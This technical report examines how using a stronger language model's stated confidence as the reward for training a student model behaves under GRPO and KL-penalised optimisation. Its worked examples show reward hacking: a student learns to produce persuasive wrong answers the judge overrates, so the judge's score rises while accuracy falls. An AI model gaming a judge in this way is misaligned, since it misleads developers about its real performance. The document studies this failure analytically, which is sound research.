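# Using a stronger language model's stated confidence as a reward signal: what the signal measures and where it misleads

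## What it means to reward a model with another model's confidence

Late in their training, language models learn largely from scores. A model answers a question, the answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In arithmetic, a short program can score the answer by comparing it with the known solution. Where no known solution exists, a developer can ask a second, more accurate language model how likely the answer is to be correct, and use its reply as the score. In this report, the *student* is the model being trained and the *judge* is the model that assesses its answers.

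A student model might have to prove an inequality for all positive numbers. Proofs can take many forms and nobody has written a reference proof, so there is nothing to compare the student's attempt with. The judge receives the problem and the attempt and, when asked for the probability that the proof is correct, writes "0.9". The training program converts that text to a number and uses it as the student's reward, where 1 is full marks. Nothing in this procedure establishes whether the proof is correct. The 0.9 is the judge's *stated confidence*, meaning a probability, or a phrase such as "almost certain", that a model writes as text when asked. Papers also call this verbalised confidence.

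### Why developers want such a signal

Exact checkers cover only part of what people want models to do. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) say that checkers exist for final answers in mathematics and for code with unit tests, but not for proofs, partial credit or open-ended answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) adds instruction-following, where a response may meet some of a user's requirements and miss others, so a single right-or-wrong verdict would be too coarse even with a checker.

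Humans could mark the answers in principle, but training produces too many of them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer trivia questions or admit when they don't know the answer. One run takes 120 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight answers per question, so it needs up to 30,720 verdicts. They carried out 814 such runs.

A graded score can also be useful where a checker exists. Agnihotri and Kapoor's student, a small open model called Qwen3-1.7B, failed all eight of its attempts on 823 of 5,584 training problems. A checker scores all eight attempts on such a problem as zero, which gives the training program no basis for favoring any of them. A score between 0 and 1 can still rank them, but this helps only if the ranking reflects real differences between the attempts. For these problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor had their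 judge estimate how far each attempt got before its first mistake.

### A target to copy or a score to raise

The judge's 0.9 can enter training as a label or as a reward.

The judge's confidence can serve as a training label. If the judge gives a proof a 0.9 probability of being correct, the student model learns to output 0.9 when it assesses that proof. A label that is a probability instead of a plain right or wrong is called a *soft label*. The usual penalty for a model that outputs *q* is −[0.9 log *q* + 0.1 log(1 − *q*)], which is smallest at *q* = 0.9, so a model that minimizes it reproduces the judge's number, including any error. A cruder variant keeps only the answers that the judge scores above a threshold and trains the student to imitate their text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that filtering on unreliable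 confidence selects the wrong examples. Their position paper reports no new experiments, but the point follows from the procedure.

When a judge's confidence is used as a reward, a higher number always counts as better. Reinforcement learning adjusts the student to maximize its average reward over the training questions and the answers it produces. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) gives the standard version, in which the reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Rewarding with a judge's confidence replaces the 1 or 0 with the judge's number and changes nothing else.

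A widely used algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In Agnihotri and Kapoor's version, each step goes as follows:

1. The student writes eight answers to each of 32 problems.
2. The judge scores every answer.
3. The program subtracts from each score the mean of the eight scores for the same problem.
4. Answers with a positive remainder become more likely, and answers with a negative remainder less likely.

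Yue and Vance also divide the remainder by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Both methods include a penalty that keeps the student close to its starting model.

A student trained to copy the judge's labels picks up whatever errors those labels happen to contain. If the student is instead trained to maximise the judge's score, it is rewarded for any kind of answer the judge overrates, so it learns to produce more such answers.

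### Four numbers that look alike

Published studies use several numbers between 0 and 1 that a reader could mistake for the 0.9 in the proof example. Studies obtain these numbers in different ways, so a result about one may not hold for another.

**The judge's stated confidence in another model's answer** is the number in the example. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, gets this number by asking a judge for "True" or "False" followed by a confidence from 0 to 100. The confidence applies to the verdict, so "False" with confidence 90 means a probability of about 0.1 that the claim is true. Hsiao tested this on the quality of summaries and other texts and their faithfulness to their sources, but did not test mathematics or code or train a student.

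**The judge's token probability for "correct"** comes from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, and doesn't appear in its text. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before writing each one it assigns a probability to every possible token. Yue and Vance show their judge a question and a proposed answer, ask "Is the proposed answer correct?", and request a one-word reply. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If a judge gives "Yes" 0.72 and "No" 0.08, the score is 0.9.

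A model's confidence can be taken from the probabilities it writes or from its token probabilities, and the two can lead to different decisions. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both with Qwen3.8-27B, which used the probabilities to choose its own actions in simulated household tasks. It completed 49.3% of the tasks with probabilities written into a structured reply and 45.0% with token probabilities. With one attempt per task, that gap could be due to chance, and choosing an action is a different task from marking an answer.

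The choice between token probabilities and a written confidence number often depends on what the model's provider makes available. Hsiao records that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities to outside users and that Google stopped returning them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens, compared with twenty for GPT-4o. For several of the strongest closed models, then, outside developers can get only the written number.

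**A model's stated confidence in its own answer** involves no separate judge. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models to answer factual questions and give the probability that each answer was right. These probabilities are a poor substitute for a judge's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when a user supplies the same answer.

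A model's confidence in its own answers is also used in training, which is easy to confuse with using a judge's confidence as the reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes a method called RLCR, in which a model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. The reward depends on whether the answer is right according to an answer key and on how well the confidence fits that result. In the proof example, by contrast, the judge's confidence is itself the reward.

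**A quality grade**, such as 8 out of 10 for helpfulness, differs from a probability, even when divided by ten, because it can't be checked by counting correct answers. If a judge gives many answers a probability of 0.8, about four in five should be correct, and someone with the solutions could check. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares two responses and writes a helpfulness score for each. The paper calls these scores calibrated, but the developers compared the judge with labels generated by another model, not with the preferences of Indian-language users.

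Some methods combine grades with token probabilities. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) uses several judges to grade answers against a rubric (a list of criteria) and gives more weight to judges whose token probabilities indicate more confidence. A token probability of 0.9 for the grade "8" means the judge was very likely to write "8". It does not measure how likely the answer is to be correct.

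Few training experiments use the exact number in the proof example. Yue and Vance use a threshold to turn a token probability into a 1 or a 0, and most of their judges are about the size of the student. The Indic model's judge writes grades. Agnihotri and Kapoor use a much larger judge (27 billion parameters against the student's 1.7 billion), but their reward comes from a component trained to output probabilities directly, and they work for the company that built it.

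### Measuring a probability

A judge is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers it gives 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), for which a perfect score is zero. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the mean probability and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The result depends on how one draws the bins. Agnihotri and Kapoor use ten bins of equal width, while Hsiao uses bins that hold equal numbers of answers. Tian and colleagues average the squared gaps instead. ECE figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

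*Discrimination* is the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures it: the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order matters. A judge that adds 0.1 to every score becomes less trustworthy as a source of probabilities and keeps its AUROC. (The "AUC" in Tian and colleagues' tables is something else: it tracks accuracy as a model answers a growing share of the questions, starting from those it is surest of.)

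The *Brier score* responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. It is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its actual estimate. If it estimates the probability of a correct answer as *p* and reports *q*, its expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* = *p*.

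Under many natural-looking scoring rules, honest reporting doesn't give the highest expected score. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability *q* that an answer is right, and scores *q* if it is right and 1 − *q* if it is wrong. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 scores 0.58 on average by reporting 0.7, but 0.70 by reporting 1.

A proper scoring rule scores a forecast by comparing it with an outcome. When a judge replaces a missing answer key, there is no outcome to compare its forecast with during training, so the student's reward is the judge's forecast.

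### Ten answers, three judges

Suppose a student makes ten attempts at one problem and seven are correct. Judge A assigns 0.9 to all ten. Its calibration gap is 0.2, and its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Judge B assigns 0.7 to all ten. Its gap is zero and its Brier score is 0.21, so it does better than A on both measures. Judge C assigns 0.8 to each correct attempt and 0.5 to each wrong one.

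| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the seven correct answers | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Score for the three wrong answers | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Correct answer's score minus group mean | 0 | 0 | +0.09 |
| Wrong answer's score minus group mean | 0 | 0 | −0.21 |

Judge B is perfectly calibrated but gives right and wrong answers the same score. Under GRPO, every attempt's score then equals the group mean, every remainder is zero, and the student learns nothing from the problem. Judge C has the worst calibration of the three but is the only one that gives a usable reward. If the program also divides by the spread, as Yue and Vance's does, C's scores produce almost exactly the update that an answer key would. Without that division, the update has the same direction but 30% of the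 size.

Researchers know that a forecaster can be well calibrated without being accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense illustrate the difference with a forecaster who always says 0.7. Agnihotri and Kapoor report expected calibration error (ECE) but don't use it to choose between methods, because always guessing the base rate can achieve a perfect ECE of zero.

AUROC can also mislead when the answers come from many problems. A judge that gives high scores to easy problems and low scores to hard ones ranks correct answers above wrong ones overall, but it may give similar scores to all eight attempts at any one problem, and GRPO compares only those eight. Yue and Vance's data show this tendency. Among correct answers, the judges' token probabilities for different answers to the same question had an intraclass correlation of 0.61 (1 would mean identical scores within each question), so differences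 between questions accounted for much of the variation in scores.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that had strong accuracy on a fixed test set, but whose scores late in a training run barely varied within any of the groups the researchers inspected. A smaller judge whose scores varied more produced the better student. The researchers inspected eight groups of four answers per judge, and the scores came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, so this example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

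Calibration matters again when a reward is compared with a fixed value. Yue and Vance give the student a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know". If a developer used the judge's probability directly as the reward for an answer under that scheme, Judge A's inflated 0.9 would favour answering even on problems the student usually gets wrong. Calibration also matters when a score must pass a threshold to count as correct. One of Yue and Vance's judges gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, but their strictest setting required a score above 0.98, so the right answer received no reward.

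A developer with some marked answers can correct the level of a judge's scores by *recalibration*, which passes every score through a simple fitted function. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a two-parameter curve on 1,024 marked answers. For a judge whose confidence they read from its token probabilities, the curve turns a raw 0.9 into about 0.69. Such a curve preserves the order of the scores, so it could bring Judge A down to Judge B's 0.7 but could not make either judge discriminate between correct and incorrect answers. The marked answers came from four models other than the student, and the curve stayed fixed while the student's own answers changed. Developers therefore also need to measure a judge's calibration *on-policy*, on the answers that the student produces during training.

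## Theory: what training does to a judge's probability

A judge's probability affects the student only through the arithmetic of the training rule, which is simple enough to do by hand. The same arithmetic applies to any number used as the reward, including a stated confidence, a token probability, or the output of a *reward model* (a network trained on people's choices between answers to give each answer a score). The experiments behind it mostly used reward models or exact checkers, so the equations are more likely to hold for a stated confidence than the measured numbers are.

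### Only differences within a group count

Suppose a student writes three answers to one problem, one right and two wrong. The judge gives the right answer 0.95 and the wrong ones 0.90 and 0.60. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, 0.817, from each score. The remainder is the answer's *credit*, which papers call its advantage.

| | Right answer | Persuasive wrong answer | Weak wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
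| Judge's score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Credit | +0.13 | +0.08 | −0.22 |
| Credit divided by the group's standard deviation | +0.86 | +0.54 | −1.40 |
| Credit from an answer key | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The judge ranks these answers perfectly, yet the persuasive wrong answer gets positive credit and becomes more likely. An answer gets positive credit when it scores above the group mean, and the weak answer lowers that mean. The persuasive answer would have lost credit only if it had scored below 0.775.

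Further training partly corrects the mistake once weak answers have become rare. A typical group might then contain two right answers that the judge scores at 0.95 and one persuasive wrong answer that it scores at 0.90. The mean is 0.933, which gives the wrong answer a credit of −0.03. An answer key would give it −0.67, so the student unlearns the error far more slowly with the judge.

A constant bias has no effect. If the judge's scores were all 0.2 lower, at 0.75, 0.70 and 0.40, the mean would also fall by 0.2 and every credit would stay the same. This holds beyond GRPO, because the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to one, so adding the same amount to every answer's score cancels out on average. If the scores are all equal, as Judge B's were earlier, every credit is zero.

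The spacing of the scores does matter. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on training time that depends on the variance of the reward over the answers the student is likely to write. With idealised, very small training steps, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. If two judges rank answers identically but one squeezes its scores into a tenth of the other's range, its variance is a hundred times smaller and the bound on training time is about 4.6 times higher. A reward model that orders every pair correctly can therefore train a student more slowly than a less accurate one. The variance also depends on the student, so a judge may separate one student's answers well and give another's nearly identical scores.

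Many GRPO programs also divide each credit by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which removes their scale as well as their level. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in a group of two, only the sign of the difference between the scores remains. Scores of 0.91 and 0.90 therefore train the student as strongly as 0.99 and 0.01. Larger groups have no such simple rule. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) computed the effect numerically for a reward that included a bonus for varied answers, and found that the division moved the point where training settles by up to 0.19.

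Dividing by the standard deviation can help when a judge's scores are in the right order but too close together, but it can also magnify noise. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, and the judge gives seven of them 0.10 and one 0.12. With an answer key, every answer would get zero credit. With the judge's scores, the answer scored 0.12 gets +2.65 after division and the others get −0.38, the same values they would get with an answer key if that one answer were right.

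Groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong are common. If a student solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of *G* answers is unanimous in this sense with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For *p* = 0.05 and eight answers, that is 66%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and gets 44% for groups of eight. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main training runs, the figure was 57%. Their program doesn't divide, and they report that such groups gave the student almost no usable signal. With division, the judge's small preferences in those groups would have produced full-sized updates, whether or not they tracked anything real.

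The division also shifts weight between problems. For right-or-wrong rewards with *k* correct answers out of *G*, Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the update is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G* times the contrast between right and wrong answers, and that this factor is squared without the division. The division therefore raises the weight of a problem with one correct answer in eight from 44% to 66% of the weight of an evenly split problem. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias and recommends leaving the division out. Another reason to leave it out when using a judge is that it discards the information that the judge scored the answers similarly.

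The level of the scores does matter when a program compares them with a fixed number, as in the earlier examples of a threshold and a reward for "I don't know". A single threshold can also mean different things in different subjects. Before recalibration, Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was right about 94% of the answers it scored above 0.9 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, but only 74% on coding problems. A filter set at 0.9 would let in four times as many errors on code. (The judge's number came from a trained readout, so a written confidence might behave differently.)

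If a program adds the judge's probability to a reward for brevity, a constant bias in the probability still cancels, but a compressed scale does not, because halving the gaps between the judge's scores doubles the relative weight of brevity. If the program multiplies the two rewards, even a constant bias no longer cancels.

### A judge is calibrated for particular answers

Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to 1,000 answers, and 900 of them are correct, so the judge is perfectly calibrated at that score. The 100 wrong answers share some quality that misleads the judge, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout. If training makes wrong answers of this kind ten times as common while the number of correct answers stays the same, the judge will give 0.9 to 900 correct answers and 1,000 wrong ones, and accuracy at that score will fall to 900/1,900, or 47%.

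The judge gives every text the same score as before. If persuasive wrong answers become *m* times as common relative to correct ones, the share of answers scored 0.9 that are correct becomes 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1*m*). It is 82% when *m* is 2, 64% when *m* is 5 and 50% when *m* is 9. Calibration therefore depends on both the judge and the distribution of answers, which training changes.

A tenfold increase may sound extreme, but the student doesn't need to invent anything to bring it about. Consider 1,000 attempts at easy problems and 1,000 at hard ones:

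- On the easy problems, 900 attempts are right and score 0.9. The other 100 are wrong and score 0.
- On the hard problems, 100 attempts are wrong but persuasive and score 0.9. The other 900 are wrong and score 0.

The judge is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, and its mean score of 0.45 equals the student's accuracy. Training then teaches the student to give only answers that the judge scores at 0.9. Every answer to an easy problem is then right, and every answer to a hard problem is persuasive but wrong. The mean score doubles to 0.90, while accuracy rises from 45% to 50%. The judge was wrong about the hard problems from the start, but so few of the high scores came from them that the error didn't show in the overall calibration figure.

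Recalibrating on fresh answers can correct a judge's probabilities, but it can't separate right and wrong answers that share a score. If we add 1,000 answers that the judge scores 0.3, 300 of them correct, to the original 1,000, the AUROC over all 2,000 is 0.81. If every kind of wrong answer then becomes ten times as common, as might happen when a developer switches to harder problems, accuracy drops to 47% among answers scored 0.9 and to 4% among those scored 0.3, but AUROC stays at 0.81. Fitting a new curve is enough in this case, because it corrects the probabilities and the ranking hasn't worsened. If only the persuasive wrong answers, those scored 0.9, become ten times as common, AUROC falls to 0.58. A new curve would correctly turn 0.9 into 0.47, but the right answers and the persuasive wrong ones would still share a score.

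In Agnihotri and Kapoor's results on hard problems, the judge's overestimate seems to come more from the change in problems than from the student learning to make persuasive errors. When they trained only on problems that the student mostly failed, the judge's mean probability was 0.28 against a true accuracy of 0.17, yet its AUROC was still 0.89. They attribute the gap to a calibration curve fitted on answers of mixed difficulty.

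Razin and colleagues raise the same concern about ranking. They warn that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the student's answers differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

### How far the student moves

The penalty for drifting away from the starting model sets how strongly a difference in the judge's scores changes the student's behaviour.

Let π₀(*y*) be the starting model's probability of writing answer *y*, π(*y*) the student's probability after training, and *r*(*y*) the reward. The usual objective is the student's average reward minus β times the average of log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)]. That second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student has moved, and β sets the price of moving. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) writes out the solution line by line:

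1. Since *r* equals β log exp(*r*/β), the whole objective is β times the average of log[π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β)/π(*y*)].
2. Define π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β)/*Z*, where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.
3. The objective is then β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*.
4. The student can't change *Z*, and a KL divergence is never negative. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best student is π\*.

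Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(*r*/β). In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They note that without the penalty, the best student gives only the highest-scoring answer, or spreads its probability over the top answers if several tie.

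Whether the evidence is a real probability depends on the reward. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that answer *y* is correct, then by Bayes' rule the distribution of answers *given that they are correct* is proportional to π₀(*y*) × *p*(*y*). For training to produce this distribution, exp(*r*/β) has to equal *p*, so the reward must be β log *p*. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues derive the same condition in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). With this reward, training multiplies the odds of an answer with a 0.9 probability of being correct, relative to one with a 0.6 probability, by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

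Using *p* itself as the reward gives a factor of exp(0.3/β). This is about 20 when β = 0.1 and about 1,800 when β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a widely used training library.

Agnihotri and Kapoor say that a calibrated reward makes this kind of training a principled Bayesian update. Strictly, that requires the reward to be the logarithm of the probability, but theirs is the probability itself. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the more careful term "pseudo-likelihood" for exp(*r*/β). Agnihotri and Kapoor also set β to 0.001, which makes exp(*r*/β) about 10¹³⁰ times larger for a reward of 0.9 than for a reward of 0.6. Their training stopped after 100 steps, when the student still got 23% of test answers wrong, so in practice the length of training limited how far the student moved.

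The logarithm has drawbacks. A judge that writes "0" produces a reward of minus infinity, so the program needs a floor. Small errors near zero also become important, since 0.01 and 0.001 differ by a factor of ten. A different kind of bias now cancels. Multiplying every probability by a constant makes no difference, but subtracting 0.3 from both 0.9 and 0.6 raises their ratio from 1.5 to 2.

Wang and colleagues' main concern is a third scale, the log-odds log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which resembles the output of an ordinary reward model. With β = 1, raising the judge's *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies an answer's probability by 10 on the log-odds scale and by 1.01 on the log-probability scale. A judge is unlikely to distinguish such answers reliably, but training on the log-odds still strongly favors the one with the higher *p*.

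The choice between log-odds and log-probabilities also matters when a reward combines two judgments. Suppose one answer has a 0.9 chance of being helpful and a 0.9 chance of being harmless, while another has 0.45 and 0.99. Adding log-odds gives the two answers the same reward. Adding log-probabilities favours the first by a factor of 1.8, which is the ratio of their chances of being both helpful and harmless if the two judgments are independent.

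These formulas describe an ideal end point, but standard GRPO has a different one. Vojnovic and Yun show that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards and GRPO's form of the KL penalty both move the end point away from π\*. Training that only subtracts the mean reward and uses the direct KL penalty has π\* as its end point.

### When a higher score means a worse student

The formula for π\* also shows how optimising an imperfect reward first helps and then does harm. Suppose 40% of a student's answers are right, 59.9% are plainly wrong, and 0.1% are wrong in a rare way that the judge overrates. The judge scores these three kinds of answer 0.90, 0.50 and 0.97. The table shows the best student under each reward, assuming these scores stay fixed.

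| Reward | Right answers | Overrated wrong answers | Judge's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40% | 0.1% | 0.66 |
| β log *p* | 55% | 0.1% | 0.72 |
| *p*, with β = 0.1 | 97% | 0.5% | 0.89 |
| *p*, with β = 0.02 | 92% | 8% | 0.91 |
| *p*, with β = 0.01 | 27% | 73% | 0.95 |
| *p*, with β = 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0.97 |

The judge's mean score rises with each row of the table, while accuracy climbs to 97% and then falls to zero. A developer who watched only the judge's score would see steady progress, even as accuracy fell.

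Early gains come from dropping the plainly wrong answers, which the judge identifies easily. Once those are gone, training can raise the score further only by replacing right answers with overrated ones, which score just 0.07 higher. Only one in a thousand of the starting model's answers was overrated, so a test on a few hundred of them could easily have missed the problem. The Bayesian reward avoids the collapse, but its gain is much smaller.

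*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the measured reward lowers the true one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the standard experiment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller "proxy" models on its labels, and then trained students against the proxies. They could then track both the measured reward, which was the proxy's score, and the true reward, which was the gold model's score. As the student moved away from its starting point, the gap between the two scores widened, and the gold score rose and then fell.

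For reinforcement learning, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fits the gold reward with the curve *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* depend on things like the size of the proxy. The curve peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to zero at *e* times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. A developer can't estimate *a*/*b*, and so can't locate the peak, without some access to the true reward.

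In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding the drift penalty raised the proxy's score at a given distance from the start without measurably improving the gold score at that distance. The penalty seems to have worked much as stopping early would, whereas Liu and colleagues give the usual justification, that it keeps the student near the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate. In the same experiments, a larger student gained less from the proxy than a smaller one but showed about the same amount of over-optimisation.

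This pattern can also appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train a student directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

The rise and fall probably carries over to a judge's stated confidence, since the argument behind it requires only that the score overrate some answers the student can produce. The fitted constants do not carry over, because Gao and colleagues' proxies were trained to imitate the gold model and a judge asked for a probability was not. The ceiling at 1 limits how much a judge can overrate an answer, but a small β can turn even a small gap into a large preference.

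### Copying a soft label

A student trained to reproduce the judge's number has a fixed target rather than a direction to push in. The usual penalty for soft labels, the cross-entropy given earlier, has slope −*t*/*q* + (1 − *t*)/(1 − *q*) for a label *t* and an estimate *q*. The slope is zero only at *q* = *t*, whether or not the answer was correct.

When a student can't distinguish between certain answers, it has to give them all the same estimate, and the best estimate is the mean of their labels. If the labels are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, it learns to predict 0.8. Averaging reduces random variation in the judge's labels, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. If only 60% of those answers are correct, the student still learns to predict 0.8, and more labels from the same judge only make that estimate more stable.

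Answers marked with their true outcome (1 or 0) pull the student's estimate towards the truth in proportion to their share of the data. Suppose a student trained on outcomes alone would settle at 0.6. If only a random quarter of the answers carry outcomes and the rest carry labels averaging 0.8, it settles at 0.75.

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, and Wang and colleagues use this fact to show that a reward model trained on good-or-bad labels recovers the probability of the label. This guarantee applies only to the label, so when a judge supplies it, the student recovers the judge's opinion. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *ConfTuner* that training a model's confidence on another model's judgments, as earlier methods did, brings in that model's bias.

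Training a student to copy a biased probability is still safer than using that probability as a reward. If the student has enough data and capacity to match its labels, it reproduces an error of 0.2 in the label without making it larger.

Filtering by confidence loses this protection, even though it uses ordinary supervised training. In the example with easy and hard problems, the only answers to hard problems that pass a filter at 0.9 are persuasive wrong ones. A student trained to imitate the filtered answers ends up with the same mean score (0.90) and accuracy (50%) as one trained on the reward.

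### A probability that nobody checks

Methods that train a model to state its confidence in its own answers can use a proper scoring rule, because they check each stated number against an outcome. *ConfTuner* squares the distance between the outcome and each number the model might write, then averages these squared errors, weighting each by the model's probability of writing that number. Li and colleagues prove that the average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance of being correct. For an answer that is right two times in three, that number is 67%. Training requires knowing whether each answer is correct.

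The RLCR method in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* has the same requirement. It starts with the usual reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81.

When the judge's confidence is itself the reward, that comparison is missing. If the judge writes 0.9 for a wrong answer, the student receives a reward of 0.9. The judge's weights are normally frozen, so the error does nothing to make later errors less likely. Training the judge on the same reward would be worse, because it could maximize the total by writing 1 for every answer. If it did, all credits would be zero and the student would stop learning.

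A judge may still be accurate. It may have learned good probabilities earlier, since learning to predict text is training under a proper scoring rule, and its developers may have trained it further on questions with known answers. But that training used texts other than the student's, and the student is now being trained to write whatever the judge scores highly.

A developer can restore the comparison by marking a small random sample of the student's answers. If the developer marks 1% of them and trains the judge with the Brier score on those alone, the judge's expected penalty is a hundredth of what it would be if the developer marked them all. The same report still minimises the penalty, though the incentive to give that report is weaker. The sample has to come from the student's current answers, because a judge checked only against old ones isn't penalised for overrating a kind of answer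 that the student has since learned to produce.

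## Measurements of models' confidence in their own answers

Most evidence about how well language models estimate probabilities comes from experiments in which a model answers a question and then rates its confidence in that answer. These experiments are simpler than judging, and they are convenient because they can use any set of questions with known answers. However, they don't test the judge's task, which is to rate text that another model wrote.

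### From token probabilities to stated confidence

In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had a model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. They used the probability the model assigned to the token "True" as its confidence. Tian and colleagues count the study among several that found large pretrained models' probabilities well calibrated after rescaling with one fitted parameter.

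The most widely used chat models, however, are also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which favours answers that people prefer. This encourages a model to put most of its probability on the preferred answer, regardless of how likely it is to be right. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally made the token probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less well calibrated. They asked whether such models could still state their uncertainty accurately in words.

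Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to check whether each answer matched the reference. The table gives their squared version of expected calibration error (ECE) for ChatGPT.

| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
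|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Share of ten sampled replies that call the answer true | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated together with the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated for four guesses, keeping the most probable | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Stated in a second turn, after the answer | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |

When ChatGPT stated its confidence together with its answer, it did better than either sampling method on all three datasets, though the advantage on SciQ was small unless the prompt asked for four guesses. GPT-4 showed the same pattern, and its error on TriviaQA fell from 0.078 to 0.024. Claude 1's stated confidence, however, did worse than agreement among samples on SciQ (an error of 0.265 against 0.216) and slightly worse on TruthfulQA.

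The improvement was mostly in the level of the confidence scores. In Tian and colleagues' tests of ChatGPT, AUC, which depends on how the scores rank the answers and not on their level, hardly changed when stated confidence replaced agreement among samples. It went from 0.869 to 0.879 on TriviaQA and from 0.752 to 0.744 on SciQ.

The method in the last row of the table is the closest to judging, because the model rates an existing answer. ChatGPT's stated confidence was less well calibrated with this method than when it gave its answer and confidence together, and on SciQ it was also less well calibrated than both sampling methods.

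Tian and colleagues' study mainly compares stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers, though people often cite it as showing that stated confidence beats token probabilities. The researchers had no token probabilities for most of their models, so they estimated them by drawing ten answers per question and taking the share that agreed.

### Overconfidence

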